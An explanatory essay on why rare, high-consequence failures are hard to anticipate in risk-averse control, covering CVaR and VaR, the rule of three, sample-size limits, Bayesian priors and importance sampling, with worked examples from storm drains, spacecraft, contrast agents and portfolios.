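# Why rare, high-consequence failures are hard to anticipate in risk-averse control

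## What risk-averse control needs to know about rare harm

Risk-averse control is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. It aims to keep a system's worst outcomes tolerable, whereas classical methods aim for good average performance. Researchers have developed it for storm drains, spacecraft and robots, and have proposed it for cancer treatment. A designer who wants to limit the worst outcomes has to know how bad they are and how often they happen, but simulations, experiments and operating records contain very little information about either.

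### The parts of a control problem

*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) studies a small urban drainage system with two tanks connected by a valve. Rain runs off the streets into both tanks. A storm sewer drains the second tank harmlessly into a nearby body of water, but the storm sewer has limited capacity. When the water rises above 3 feet in the first tank or 4 feet in the second, the excess spills into a combined sewer, which also carries untreated wastewater. If the combined sewer overfills, it releases a mixture of stormwater and sewage into the environment.

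The *state* of this system is the pair of water levels. The *action* is the position of the valve, anywhere from closed to open, which the controller can reset every three minutes for an hour. The *disturbance* is the rate of runoff, an uncertain input that the controller does not choose. The equations of flow use the state, action and disturbance to calculate the water levels three minutes later, and this repeats twenty times. A *policy* is the rule by which the controller chooses its action from what it has observed, such as "open the valve fully whenever the first tank is the fuller one". A *cost* is a number that measures how badly one run went, with larger numbers being worse. Chapman and colleagues use the greatest height, in feet, that the water in either tank reached above its spill level during the hour, or zero if neither tank spilled.

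Because the runoff is random, the cost Z is random too, even with the starting levels and the policy held fixed. A policy can only change the probability distribution of Z. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a distribution, and someone has to decide which distributions are better than others.

### Average, worst case, and the ground between

The classical choice is the policy with the lowest average cost. *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities* (2026) makes the standard objection that such a policy can neglect rare outcomes that are dangerous in a safety-critical system, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) makes a similar one. This can happen because, as Chapman (2022) points out in the conference talk *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*, distributions with very different shapes can have the same average.

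Robust control, at the other extreme, doesn't use probabilities. The designer sets bounds on the disturbance, assumes it will take the most harmful value within them, and minimizes the resulting cost. This works badly for disturbances with no natural bound (the usual bell-curve model of sensor noise allows any value), and it can produce very cautious designs. Chapman and colleagues observe that a city may be unable to afford ordinary drains built for the worst case.

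Risk-averse measures fall between the two. In *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) designed two controllers to point a flexible spacecraft with 43 uncertain parameters, most of them mechanical properties. The first had to meet its requirements under the worst combination of those parameters, while the second, a risk-averse design, had to meet them only on average over the worst 5 percent of combinations. Both designs minimized the variance of the actuator commands caused by sensor noise, and the second did about 30 percent better. But on a stability-margin requirement, where any value above 1 breaks the limit, the second controller's worst combination reached 2.05, compared with 0.93 for the first.

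Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare the 2.05 case is. Kassarian and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations, and the highest value among them was 1.58. The 2.05 came from a separate algorithm that searches directly for bad combinations. If the engineers have the right distributions for all 43 parameters, the random draws show with very high confidence that no more than one combination in a thousand is worse than 1.58. The draws do not give a probability for the 2.05 case, which is about twice the limit.

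### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A designer can put extra weight on bad outcomes in many ways, such as adding the variance to the average or using exponential utility, which inflates large costs before averaging them. But the setting in exponential utility is hard to interpret. Chapman shows simulations of a thermostat in which turning the setting toward more caution can raise both the mean and the variance of the cost.

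Two measures from finance are easier to interpret. Both use a *tail level*, α, which is the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration. (Kassarian and colleagues write β = 95% where α would be 0.05.) The *value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the cost exceeded in only a fraction α of runs; formally, it is the smallest number z for which the probability that Z ≤ z is at least 1 − α. The *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of runs. VaR marks where the tail begins, so increasing the costs beyond that point raises CVaR but leaves VaR unchanged.

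A formula that Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev's work of 2000 makes CVaR practical to compute:

CVaR = the minimum over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α }

E is the average over all runs, and s is a trial threshold. The expression is the sum of s and the average amount by which the cost exceeds s, divided by α. Raising s slightly increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by the same amount times P(Z > s)/α. These changes cancel when P(Z > s) equals α, which happens when s is the VaR. The second term is then the average overshoot among the worst fraction α of runs, and the sum is their average cost. The formula also holds when many runs share the same cost, so that no threshold cuts off exactly a fraction α. For any fixed s, the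 quantity to minimize is an average, so a designer can solve one average-cost problem for each value of s and keep the best result. For the two tanks, with four variants of the design, this took Chapman and colleagues about 54 hours on 30 processor cores.

Two made-up policies show how the measures can give different results. Policy A always has a loss of 10. Policy B has a loss of 9 in 999 of 1,000 runs and a loss of 1,009 in the other run.

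| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at α = 0.01 | 10 | 9 |
| VaR at α = 0.001 | 10 | 9 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 10 | 109 |
| CVaR at α = 0.001 | 10 | 1,009 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,009 |

The two policies have the same average, and B looks slightly better on VaR at both levels. The CVaR of 109 is the average of the worst 10 runs in a typical 1,000. One of those runs is the disaster and nine are ordinary, so the average is (1,009 + 9 × 9)/10. The formula gives the same answer at s = 9, namely 9 + (0.001 × 1,000)/0.01.

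These calculations assume that the one-in-a-thousand figure is known. If the disaster in fact strikes once in 500 runs, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is 209; if it strikes once in 2,000, the CVaR is 59. Suppose, more realistically, that an engineer knows nothing about B and tries it a hundred times. About nine times in ten, the record will contain only nines. Every measure computed from that record, including CVaR, is then 9, and B looks better than A. Switching from the average to CVaR corrects the designer's objective, but it doesn't add the missing disaster to the data.

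The choice of α also affects how valuable a design change appears. Chapman and colleagues computed how much various design changes would enlarge the set of starting water levels from which some policy could hold the CVaR to 1 foot or less. At α = 0.99, which is nearly the plain average, replacing the valve with a pump enlarged the set by 93 percent, and giving the first tank its own storm-sewer outlet enlarged it by 8 percent. At α = 0.00005, the worst one hour in 20,000, the outlet added about 5 percent but the pump made the set ten times as large, so a city that looked only at averages would badly undervalue the pump.

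The figure for the worst hour in 20,000 comes from a model rather than from observing 20,000 storms. Chapman and colleagues ran a design storm, a synthetic rainfall series based on historical data that local governments use in setting regulations, through drainage software. They then chose a runoff distribution to resemble the output, with a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second, a variance of 9.9 and some skew toward heavy flows. Each three-minute draw is independent of the one before, whereas real downpours persist, and the difference matters most in the tail. Under independence, the average runoff over an hour has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A rate of 16 cubic feet per second is therefore unremarkable for three minutes, but an hour that averages 16 is more than five standard deviations above the mean. The model's worst hour in 20,000 may well be milder than the real one, which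 is acceptable in an example meant to illustrate a method but would make the model a poor basis for sizing a sewer.

### Wang and Chapman's claim

Wang and Chapman's survey of the field, *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, which they first posted in 2021 and a journal accepted in 2022, ends with an account of why rare, high-consequence situations are hard to anticipate. The account runs together three statements that are easier to assess apart:

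- Simulators and hardware tests represent the world imperfectly.
- Anticipating rare harm takes either selective sampling or a very large number of samples.
- A large number of samples is not always obtainable, and blood samples from a patient with leukaemia are a case in point.

These three statements call for different kinds of evidence. The first is an empirical question about particular simulators and test rigs, and the answer could differ a lot between a drainage model and a model of a human body. The second is mostly mathematical. The word "either" matters there, because selective sampling (importance sampling, in the standard version) can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by somebody who already knows roughly where the failures lie. The third concerns money, time and what is ethical to do to a patient. The statements also depend on one another. If the simulator were faithful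 and each run took little computing, rarity would mostly just mean more runs. The problem is hard when an approximate simulator can be run millions of times but the real system can be measured only a handful of times.

The second statement is too broad if taken literally. The search that found the spacecraft's 2.05 used known equations and bounds, not selective sampling or brute force. Formal verification goes further and can prove that a system has no failures, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, although it often fails to scale to large systems. Calculating CVaR requires a probability, which neither method provides.

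Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in a different way. To keep CVaR on target, their method adjusts as losses come in, without assuming anything about how the data arise. They test it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models. But the guarantee covers losses already incurred, over the long run. That suits a setting where one can survive a bad round and continue, but it is little help to the owner of a dam, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

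The open questions in Chapman's talk include how to design experiments when sampling is expensive, and how to use importance sampling or the statistics of extremes to model rare, high-consequence events where data are sparse.

### Finding a failure, estimating its probability, avoiding it

A good deal of confusion about rare failures comes from treating three tasks as one. Engineers who test autonomous systems already separate the first two. Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. *Falsification* is the search for any sequence of disturbances that produces a failure. Probabilities do not enter into it: one counterexample settles the matter, however far-fetched. *Failure probability estimation* asks how often failures happen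 when disturbances arrive with their natural frequencies, so it needs a model of those frequencies, which has to come from data or from expert judgment. (Finding the single most likely failure is a further task on their list, and it needs the same model.)

Falsification can find a failure without showing how probable failure is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Going from probability estimation to individual failures is easier. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability also yields the other two results, because the estimate requires a whole distribution of failures, from which individual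 cases can be taken. Even a perfect failure probability is not enough to determine a CVaR, because it doesn't distinguish a one-inch spill from a two-foot one.

The designer must still choose a policy that avoids the harm. Corso and colleagues vary only the disturbances to a fixed system, whereas a designer also varies the system. Each candidate policy has its own *failure region*, the set of disturbances that make the system fail, and evidence about one candidate's region may be useless for the next. Kassarian and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider importance sampling for their spacecraft. A sampling distribution that suits one controller may not suit another, so the designer would have to keep revising it as the controller changes.

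Selection adds another error, because a search for the lowest observed cost favors candidates whose failures happened not to appear in the sample. With a hundred runs per policy, the engineer in the earlier example picks B over A about nine times in ten. If A is instead compared with ten policies built like B, each with its own one-in-a-thousand disaster, the engineer picks A only if all ten disasters show up in testing. The odds against that are more than ten billion to one.

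## Mathematical results on how many samples are needed

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent (the result of one does not affect the others), then the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Much of the mathematics of rare failures starts from this expression.

### The rule of three

Suppose an engineer has watched n runs and seen no failure. The true p could still be almost anything, but large values make such a clean record improbable. To find the largest p that remains credible at 95 percent confidence, the engineer sets the chance of a clean record to 5 percent and solves for p:

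(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and any p above the limit would produce n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, provided n is above 30. Raising the confidence to 99 percent only changes the 3 to 4.6, but halving the limit on p doubles the number of runs needed. A single failure in the record raises the 95 percent limit to about 4.7/n.

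*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses the risk of contrast agents, substances that make tissue show up on a scan. An agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and nobody reacts. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's. The absence of reactions is weak evidence of safety because an agent as risky as the old one would have a 78 percent chance of causing none in 167 patients, and an agent five times as risky would still have a 28 percent chance. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the new agent is no riskier than the old one would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

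The 95 percent describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular agent's risk is under 1.8 percent is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible each level of risk was before the trial.

### Plain Monte Carlo

Measuring a failure probability takes more runs than putting a ceiling on it. The basic method is *plain Monte Carlo*: run the system many times under its ordinary conditions, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and average the scores. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of n scores has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the *relative error*:

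relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

In n runs, the engineer can expect to see np failures, and the precision of the estimate of p depends almost entirely on that number. Estimating p with an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs. For a one-in-a-thousand failure, that means 100,000 runs, whereas 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of one in a thousand on p. For a one-in-a-million failure, it means 100 million runs, which would take one processor more than three years at one second per run.

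A relative error of 10 percent is only a typical error. In the lecture slides *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, Lam (2021) asks for an estimate within 5 percent of the true value with 95 percent confidence. An inequality that holds for every distribution guarantees this with 8,000/p runs, and the usual bell-curve approximation reduces the number to about 1,500/p. Lam also remarks that computers now generate runs so easily that many problems need no more sophisticated method.

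An advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that the number of uncertain inputs doesn't appear in the formula. The spacecraft with 43 uncertain parameters needs no more runs than a system with one, if the failure probability is the same.

### From failure probability to CVaR

To estimate CVaR from n runs with costs Z₁ to Zₙ, the engineer replaces the average in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a sample average:

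estimated CVaR = the minimum over s of { s + (1/(nα)) × the sum of max(Zᵢ − s, 0) }

The best s is close to the VaR, which only a fraction α of runs exceed. Deo and Murthy (2023) point out in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* that most terms of the sum are therefore zero. At α = 0.01, about 99 runs in 100 help locate the threshold but add nothing to the estimate of how far costs exceed it.

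The size of the error follows from the same kind of calculation as before. Let m₂ be the average squared overshoot, meaning the squared distance beyond the VaR, among the worst fraction α of runs. Over all runs, max(Z − s, 0) then has a mean square of αm₂, so for small α its standard deviation is about √(αm₂). Averaging over n runs divides this by √n, and the formula divides it again by α:

standard error of CVaR ≈ √(m₂/(nα))

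Here nα, the number of runs that land in the tail, has the same role as np did for a failure probability. If m₂ stays the same, making α ten times smaller requires ten times as many runs. If the overshoots follow an exponential curve, so that each further foot of water is less likely than the last by a constant factor, reducing the error to one tenth of the average overshoot takes about 200/α runs. That is 4,000 runs at α = 0.05, and 4 million for the worst hour in 20,000 that Chapman and colleagues considered for their drains.

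*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) uses a short construction to show that a better formula can't get around this limit. The construction starts with any non-negative loss and builds a system that incurs it with probability α and otherwise loses nothing. The new system's CVaR at level α equals the average of the original loss. Only about nα of n runs provide useful observations of that loss, so estimating the CVaR from n runs means estimating an ordinary average from about nα observations, whatever the method. For the related task of finding the decision with the lowest CVaR, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that every algorithm has some problem on which it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(αε²) to come within ε of the best.

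The assumption that m₂ stays the same is optimistic, because overshoots usually become larger as well as rarer further out in a heavy tail. If an engineer knows only that the costs have a finite variance, m₂ could be as large as a constant divided by α, and the number of samples needed then grows as 1/α². *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives a guarantee with this steeper rate for costs with a finite second moment.

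### Choosing a policy is harder than judging one

An engineer comparing policies needs more than an estimate that is accurate on average. In the earlier example, policy A always costs 10, and policy B costs 9 except in a one-in-1,000 disaster, which gives B a true CVaR of 109 at α = 0.01. Suppose the engineer tries B 500 times and keeps whichever policy has the lower estimated CVaR.

| Disasters in 500 runs of B | Probability | Estimated CVaR of B | Engineer's choice |
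|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 9 | B |
| One | 30% | 209 | A |
| Two or more | 9% | 409 or more | A |

No possible record gives an estimate near 109. The estimates average 109, so the method would be unbiased if B were the only policy under study. But the engineer keeps B only when the estimate is far too low. Over many repetitions, the chosen policy has an average estimated CVaR of 9.4 and an average true CVaR of 70. Decision analysts call this selection error the *optimizer's curse*.

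To see B's disaster at least once with 95 percent probability, the engineer needs 2,995 runs, close to the 3,000 that the rule of three gives. With ten policies like B, the engineer needs about 5,300 runs per policy to see each one's disaster at least once with the same probability, and with a thousand policies, about 9,900. The number of runs per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But real controllers have continuous settings, often a great many of them, so there are too many candidate policies to list.

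Deo and Murthy report that an investor choosing among 100 stocks at α = 1/40 needs about 14 years of observations to get the CVaR of the best portfolio to within 10 percent. They cite *Portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2018), which uses another name for CVaR. Caccioli and colleagues calculated the figure for an artificial market, using methods from statistical physics that they checked with simulations, although Deo and Murthy write that the 14 years have "been observed".

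In that market, the returns of all 100 stocks are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the best portfolio is an equal split. The optimizer uses only a record of past returns and picks the weights with the lowest CVaR in that record. The error is the percentage by which the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio exceeds that of the equal split. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes 3,500 returns per stock, or 14 years of daily data, and reducing it to 5 percent takes 7,200, or nearly 29 years.

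Most of the 14 years of data in the example is needed because the investor sets 100 weights at once, rather than because tail losses are rare. For a 10 percent error, Caccioli and colleagues find that the investor needs 14 returns per stock at α = 0.3, 17 at α = 0.1 and 35 at α = 1/40. A tail twelve times thinner therefore requires only two and a half times as much data.

Some features of the artificial market make estimation harder than it is in practice. The optimizer may sell short (bet on a price fall) without limit, and the calculation omits the standard penalties on extreme weights. Caccioli and colleagues accept that such penalties stabilize the result but also bias it. Other features make estimation easier than it is in practice. An investor who knew that returns followed a bell curve would need only 682 of them for a 10 percent error, but real returns have heavier tails. In a simulation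 with one heavy-tailed distribution and 50 stocks, a 5 percent error required 3.7 times as much data as under the bell curve.

The most worrying result is that as the record shrinks toward about 200 returns for the 100 stocks, the CVaR calculated from it falls toward zero while the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio grows without limit. With so few returns, some combination of stocks is likely, by pure chance, to have beaten the others at every step in the record, and the optimizer bets enormous sums on it. An investor who relied on the calculated figure would therefore feel safest when the portfolio was riskiest. Deo and Murthy also cite a 2011 empirical study by Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn on the dangers of minimizing CVaR with too few samples.

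### When nothing limits the tail

So far we have assumed that the cost of the unseen disaster is known. The rule of three limits how often an unseen outcome happens, not its cost. Suppose that 3,000 runs of a policy have all cost 9. A disaster with a probability of one in 300,000 would not appear in that many runs 99 percent of the time. If it costs 3 billion, it adds 10,000 to the policy's average cost, and if it costs 3 trillion, it adds 10 million. The engineer would have the same data in either case, so whatever upper limit on the average cost the engineer calculates from the runs, a large enough disaster would push the true average above it.

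Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this observation into a theorem. They considered any collection of distributions that includes every possible mean and every mixture of two of its members. If a procedure calculates a confidence interval for the mean from a finite sample, and the interval is always finite for even one distribution in the collection, then the collection also contains distributions for which the probability that the interval contains the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) note in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that limiting the collection to distributions with finite variance doesn't help. Chen (2023) sets out parts of the proof in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The proof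 also covers one-sided intervals and experimenters who decide after each observation whether to continue, so testing "until we are sure" doesn't avoid the problem.

CVaR is also an average, so the theorem applies to it too, and the effect is larger. A disaster that adds 10,000 to the average adds a million to the CVaR at α = 0.01. The theorem doesn't apply to VaR, because the size of a disaster doesn't affect VaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives error limits for VaR without restricting the tail, but its limits for CVaR require a light tail. This is a problem for risk-averse control, because designers move from VaR to CVaR to account for the size of disasters, which a finite sample cannot bound.

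The obvious objection is that no real cost is infinite. Water can rise only so high, and a spacecraft is worth only so much. If the engineer knows that no run can cost more than M, then n runs that all cost 9 do support a limit at 95 percent confidence:

CVaR ≤ 9 + 3(M − 9)/(nα)

With M = 1,009 and α = 0.01, 3,000 such runs give a limit of 109, which equals B's true CVaR. Showing that a policy is no worse than A, whose CVaR is 10, would take 300,000 runs without a disaster. The number of runs needed is proportional to M − 9, so an engineer who can say only that the worst case is under 10,000 needs about ten times as many. The objection is correct that knowing M makes an impossible task possible, but the task still takes many runs, and M has to come from somewhere other than the sample.

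A weaker assumption can suffice if it is specific enough. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that the analyst must know a number in advance, such as an upper limit on the variance; knowing only that the variance is finite is not enough. Hammouda and colleagues construct valid intervals using prior knowledge of the share of the variance that comes from observations of moderate size. The smaller that share might be, the wider the interval must be, and they prove that the analyst cannot learn the share from the data and use it to tighten the interval.

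Their proof uses two distributions that agree except for a rare component. At 95 percent confidence, this component has a probability of about 3/n, the same value as in the rule of three. With 200 observations, that is 1.5 percent, or about three observations on average. One sample in twenty contains none of the component, and in those samples the two distributions look identical although their means differ. Hammouda and colleagues say the rare part matters most in cases such as insurance portfolios with rare catastrophic claims and satellite positioning that may lose contact.

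Statisticians often cite the central limit theorem, under which the ordinary confidence interval becomes accurate for any fixed distribution with finite variance once the sample is large enough. The sample size required depends on the distribution's tail. Extreme value theory is an attempt to supply an assumption about the tail by extrapolating from its less extreme part.

### Independent and identical trials

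The expression (1 − p)^n is valid only if every run has the same failure probability and the runs are independent. An engineer can meet both conditions in a simulator by drawing fresh random numbers for each run, although p is then the failure probability of the simulated system. In the field, either condition may not hold.

The limit of 3/n still holds for the average p when p varies from run to run, provided the runs are independent, because the chance of a clean record is then at most what it would be if every run had the average p. But the limit may not hold in service if conditions differ from those in testing. For example, if a system fails only in storms, and storms made up 1 percent of the test runs but will make up 10 percent of its service, the limit for service is 30/n. If no storm occurred during testing, the record gives no limit on failures in storms, however long it is.

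A clean record can be much weaker evidence when its runs are not independent. Suppose a system completes 100 clean runs a day for 30 days, but its failures come from something that lasts all day, such as the weather or a badly calibrated sensor. The 3,000 runs then amount to only 30 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on the fraction of bad days. Treating every run as independent would have given a limit of 0.1 percent.

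Engineers naturally fix the cause of a failure and restart the count from zero, which can also undermine the rule. Suppose the fixes don't work and p stays at one in 1,000. Each attempt to complete 3,000 clean runs then has a 5 percent chance of success, and after 14 attempts the odds are better than even that at least one has succeeded. Anyone who saw only the successful attempt would take it for a demonstration at 95 percent confidence.

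Waiting for more data can make the problem worse. Caccioli and colleagues note that investors can't simply use longer records, because some firms are young, and economic conditions and regulations change. Twenty-nine years of daily returns would satisfy the formula, but the early years might describe a market that no longer exists. A city has the same problem if it collects rainfall data for decades while paving over its fields.

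### Prior knowledge in place of trials

The rule of three uses only n. Winkler and colleagues object that people usually know more than that. For instance, the doctors using the new contrast agent have long experience with the old one. In a Bayesian analysis, they would express their knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible risks, and then update it with the data from the 167 patients.

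Winkler and colleagues suppose that the doctors expect a risk of 0.15 percent, the same as the old agent's, and are 95 percent sure that it is below 0.75 percent. They fit a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability with two parameters, a and b. Such a prior has the same effect as having already seen a reactions among a + b patients. Here a is 0.042 and a + b is 28. After n patients without a reaction, the expected risk is

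a/(a + b + n)

which is 0.022 percent for n = 167. With 95 percent probability the risk is below 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. Reaching 0.11 percent by the rule of three would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction, so the prior has done the work of some 2,500 patients.

They also object that a cautious limit on one quantity can lead to a reckless estimate of another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit for the test's false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, giving her less than a 2 percent chance of having it, compared with about 5 percent using the Bayesian estimate of that rate.

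*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding cautious limits on separate probabilities compounds their pessimism. Suppose a system has ten independent components and each has passed 3,000 tests. Adding the ten separate limits of 0.1 percent gives a total failure probability of up to 1 percent. But the chance that all 30,000 tests succeed depends almost entirely on the sum of the ten failure probabilities, and solving for that sum gives a limit of 0.1 percent.

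These are good arguments against using 3/n mechanically, but they don't settle whether the prior should be trusted. In the formula for the expected risk, a clean record affects only n, and the value of a comes entirely from the doctors. If a is set to 1 and the prior expectation stays at 0.15 percent, the expected risk after 167 patients is 0.12 percent, more than five times the earlier answer, and the 95 percent limit rises from 0.11 to 0.36 percent. The fitted curve also implies, before the trial begins, about two chances in three that the risk is below one in a million. The doctors never stated this belief and might well reject it if asked, and data from 167 patients cannot test it.

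Noninformative priors, which are meant to add no opinion, don't avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that commonly used ones give very different results when no event has occurred. For 167 patients, the 95 percent limit ranges from nearly zero to 1.8 percent across a family of these priors. The top of the range rises to 13.3 percent for 20 patients and 23.8 percent for 10. Winkler and colleagues take this as a reason to choose the prior carefully, and it is equally a reason to doubt the result. In a later exchange, Browne and Eddings's *Letters to the Editor* (2002), Eddings preferred to publish the likelihood (how probable the data are at each level of risk) and let readers draw their own conclusions, but agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replied that analysts with small samples must think hard about the prior and should show how their conclusions change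 under other reasonable choices.

How many samples a prior can replace depends on the evidence behind it. The old agent's rate rests on a long record of real patients, so the doctors are in effect borrowing trials from a similar drug. How well this works depends on how similar the drugs are, which the new data hardly test. An engineer making a minor revision to a proven controller is in much the same position, but one with a new kind of controller, which may fail in ways that no earlier one did, has no comparable record to borrow from. For CVaR, that engineer's prior also has to cover how severe disasters that have never happened would be, and a record without disasters can't correct that part of the prior.

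## Mathematical results on when importance sampling helps

Plain Monte Carlo needs about 100/p runs to estimate a failure probability p to within 10 percent, because nearly all runs end without a failure. *Importance sampling* draws the disturbances from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. A few hundred runs can be enough to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability if the distribution is well chosen. A poor choice may require far more runs than plain Monte Carlo, and may produce a wrong answer with a small reported error.

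### The weighted estimator

Let f(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x under ordinary conditions. The failure probability p is then the integral of f over the failure region. The engineer draws n disturbances from a *proposal distribution* with density q, and gives each one a *weight*:

w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

estimated p = (1/n) × the sum of w(xᵢ) over the draws that fail

If the proposal makes a disturbance ten times as common as it really is, each failure from that disturbance counts as a tenth of a failure. The average value of the estimate is the integral of w(x)q(x) over the failure region. Since w(x)q(x) = f(x), this integral equals p. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failure-causing disturbance.

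The variance, however, depends heavily on q. The best proposal is the ordinary distribution restricted to the failure region, with density f(x)/p inside the region and zero outside. Every draw then fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer with no variance. But as *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) points out, nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains the unknown p. An engineer could draw from it by running the system under ordinary conditions and discarding every run that doesn't fail, but each failure would take 1/p runs on average, and the weights would still be unknown.

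Practical methods try to get close to this ideal. Plain Monte Carlo averages many zeros and very few ones. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains that with a good proposal, the estimate is instead an average of many small numbers, all about the same size as p.

The same weights work for CVaR:

estimated CVaR = the minimum over s of { s + (1/(nα)) × the sum of w(xᵢ) max(Zᵢ − s, 0) }

Deo and Murthy show by the same cancellation that the expression in braces is unbiased for any fixed threshold s. The ideal proposal for that s is proportional to f(x) times the overshoot, so it weights failures by both probability and severity.

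### An example with one failure region

Suppose a system has one disturbance, X, with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and fails when X is above 4. The failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10 percent.

Now let the proposal be a normal distribution with the same spread, centered at 4. About half of the draws fail, and the weight is w(x) = exp(8 − 4x). A draw at 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a draw at 5, which is much less likely under ordinary conditions, has a weight of 0.000006. If non-failures count as zero, the average squared weight is e¹⁶ × P(X > 8), or about 5.5p². Subtracting the squared mean, p², leaves a variance of 4.5p² per draw, so the relative error after n draws is √(4.5/n). Reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes about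 450 draws.

Roughly 225 of those 450 draws are failures, but they carry less information than 225 equally weighted failures would. This loss is usually measured by the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that it is approximately n/ρ, where n is the number of draws and ρ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the example ρ is 5.5, so the 450 draws have an effective sample size of about 82.

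Importance sampling saves more draws as failures become rarer. If the system fails only when X is above 8, the failure probability is about 6 in 10¹⁶, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ draws, compared with about 930 for importance sampling with a normal proposal centered at 8.

The number of draws has still doubled. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond exponential tilting* that this kind of growth is general. They study systems with normal noise of variance ε, where failures become rarer as ε shrinks. Centering the proposal on the most likely failure leaves a relative error that grows as ε^(−1/4), so the number of draws must grow as 1/√ε. This happens because only the draws in a thin layer just inside the failure region have weights that matter. They also construct a proposal that follows the shape of this layer, and prove that, near the most likely failure, its relative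 error shrinks as failures become rarer. They tested their samplers on a system with 4,000 random inputs, at noise levels where the failure probability was as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

### A second failure region

Suppose that the system also fails when X is below −4.2, and the engineer doesn't know it. The true failure probability is then about 4.5 in 100,000. The proposal centered at 4 produces a value below −4.2 about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ draws, so in practice the engineer never sees the second kind of failure. The estimate is still about 3.2 in 100,000. The relative error that the engineer calculates from the spread of the weights falls from 10 percent after 450 draws to 1 percent after 45,000, but the estimate remains 30 percent too low.

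The estimator remains unbiased, but only because its average over all possible samples includes absurdly large estimates from samples too rare to expect in practice. A draw below −4.2 would have a weight of at least 59 billion, so one such draw among 450 would put the estimated probability above 130 million.

The numbers of draws needed for a true relative error of 10 percent are as follows.

| Proposal | Failures above 4 only | Failures above 4 or below −4.2 |
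|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Normal centered at 4 | 450 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Half centered at 4, half at −4.2 | 1,000 | 550 |

An engineer who knows about both regions can divide the draws between them and needs only about 550.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The system fails above γ or below −kγ, and the proposal is centered at γ. As γ increases, the true relative variance grows exponentially, but the estimate approaches the probability of the region above γ alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample stays small. If k is less than 1, the missed region below −kγ is the more probable one. For example, if the second region were below −3, the estimate would be more than 40 times too low.

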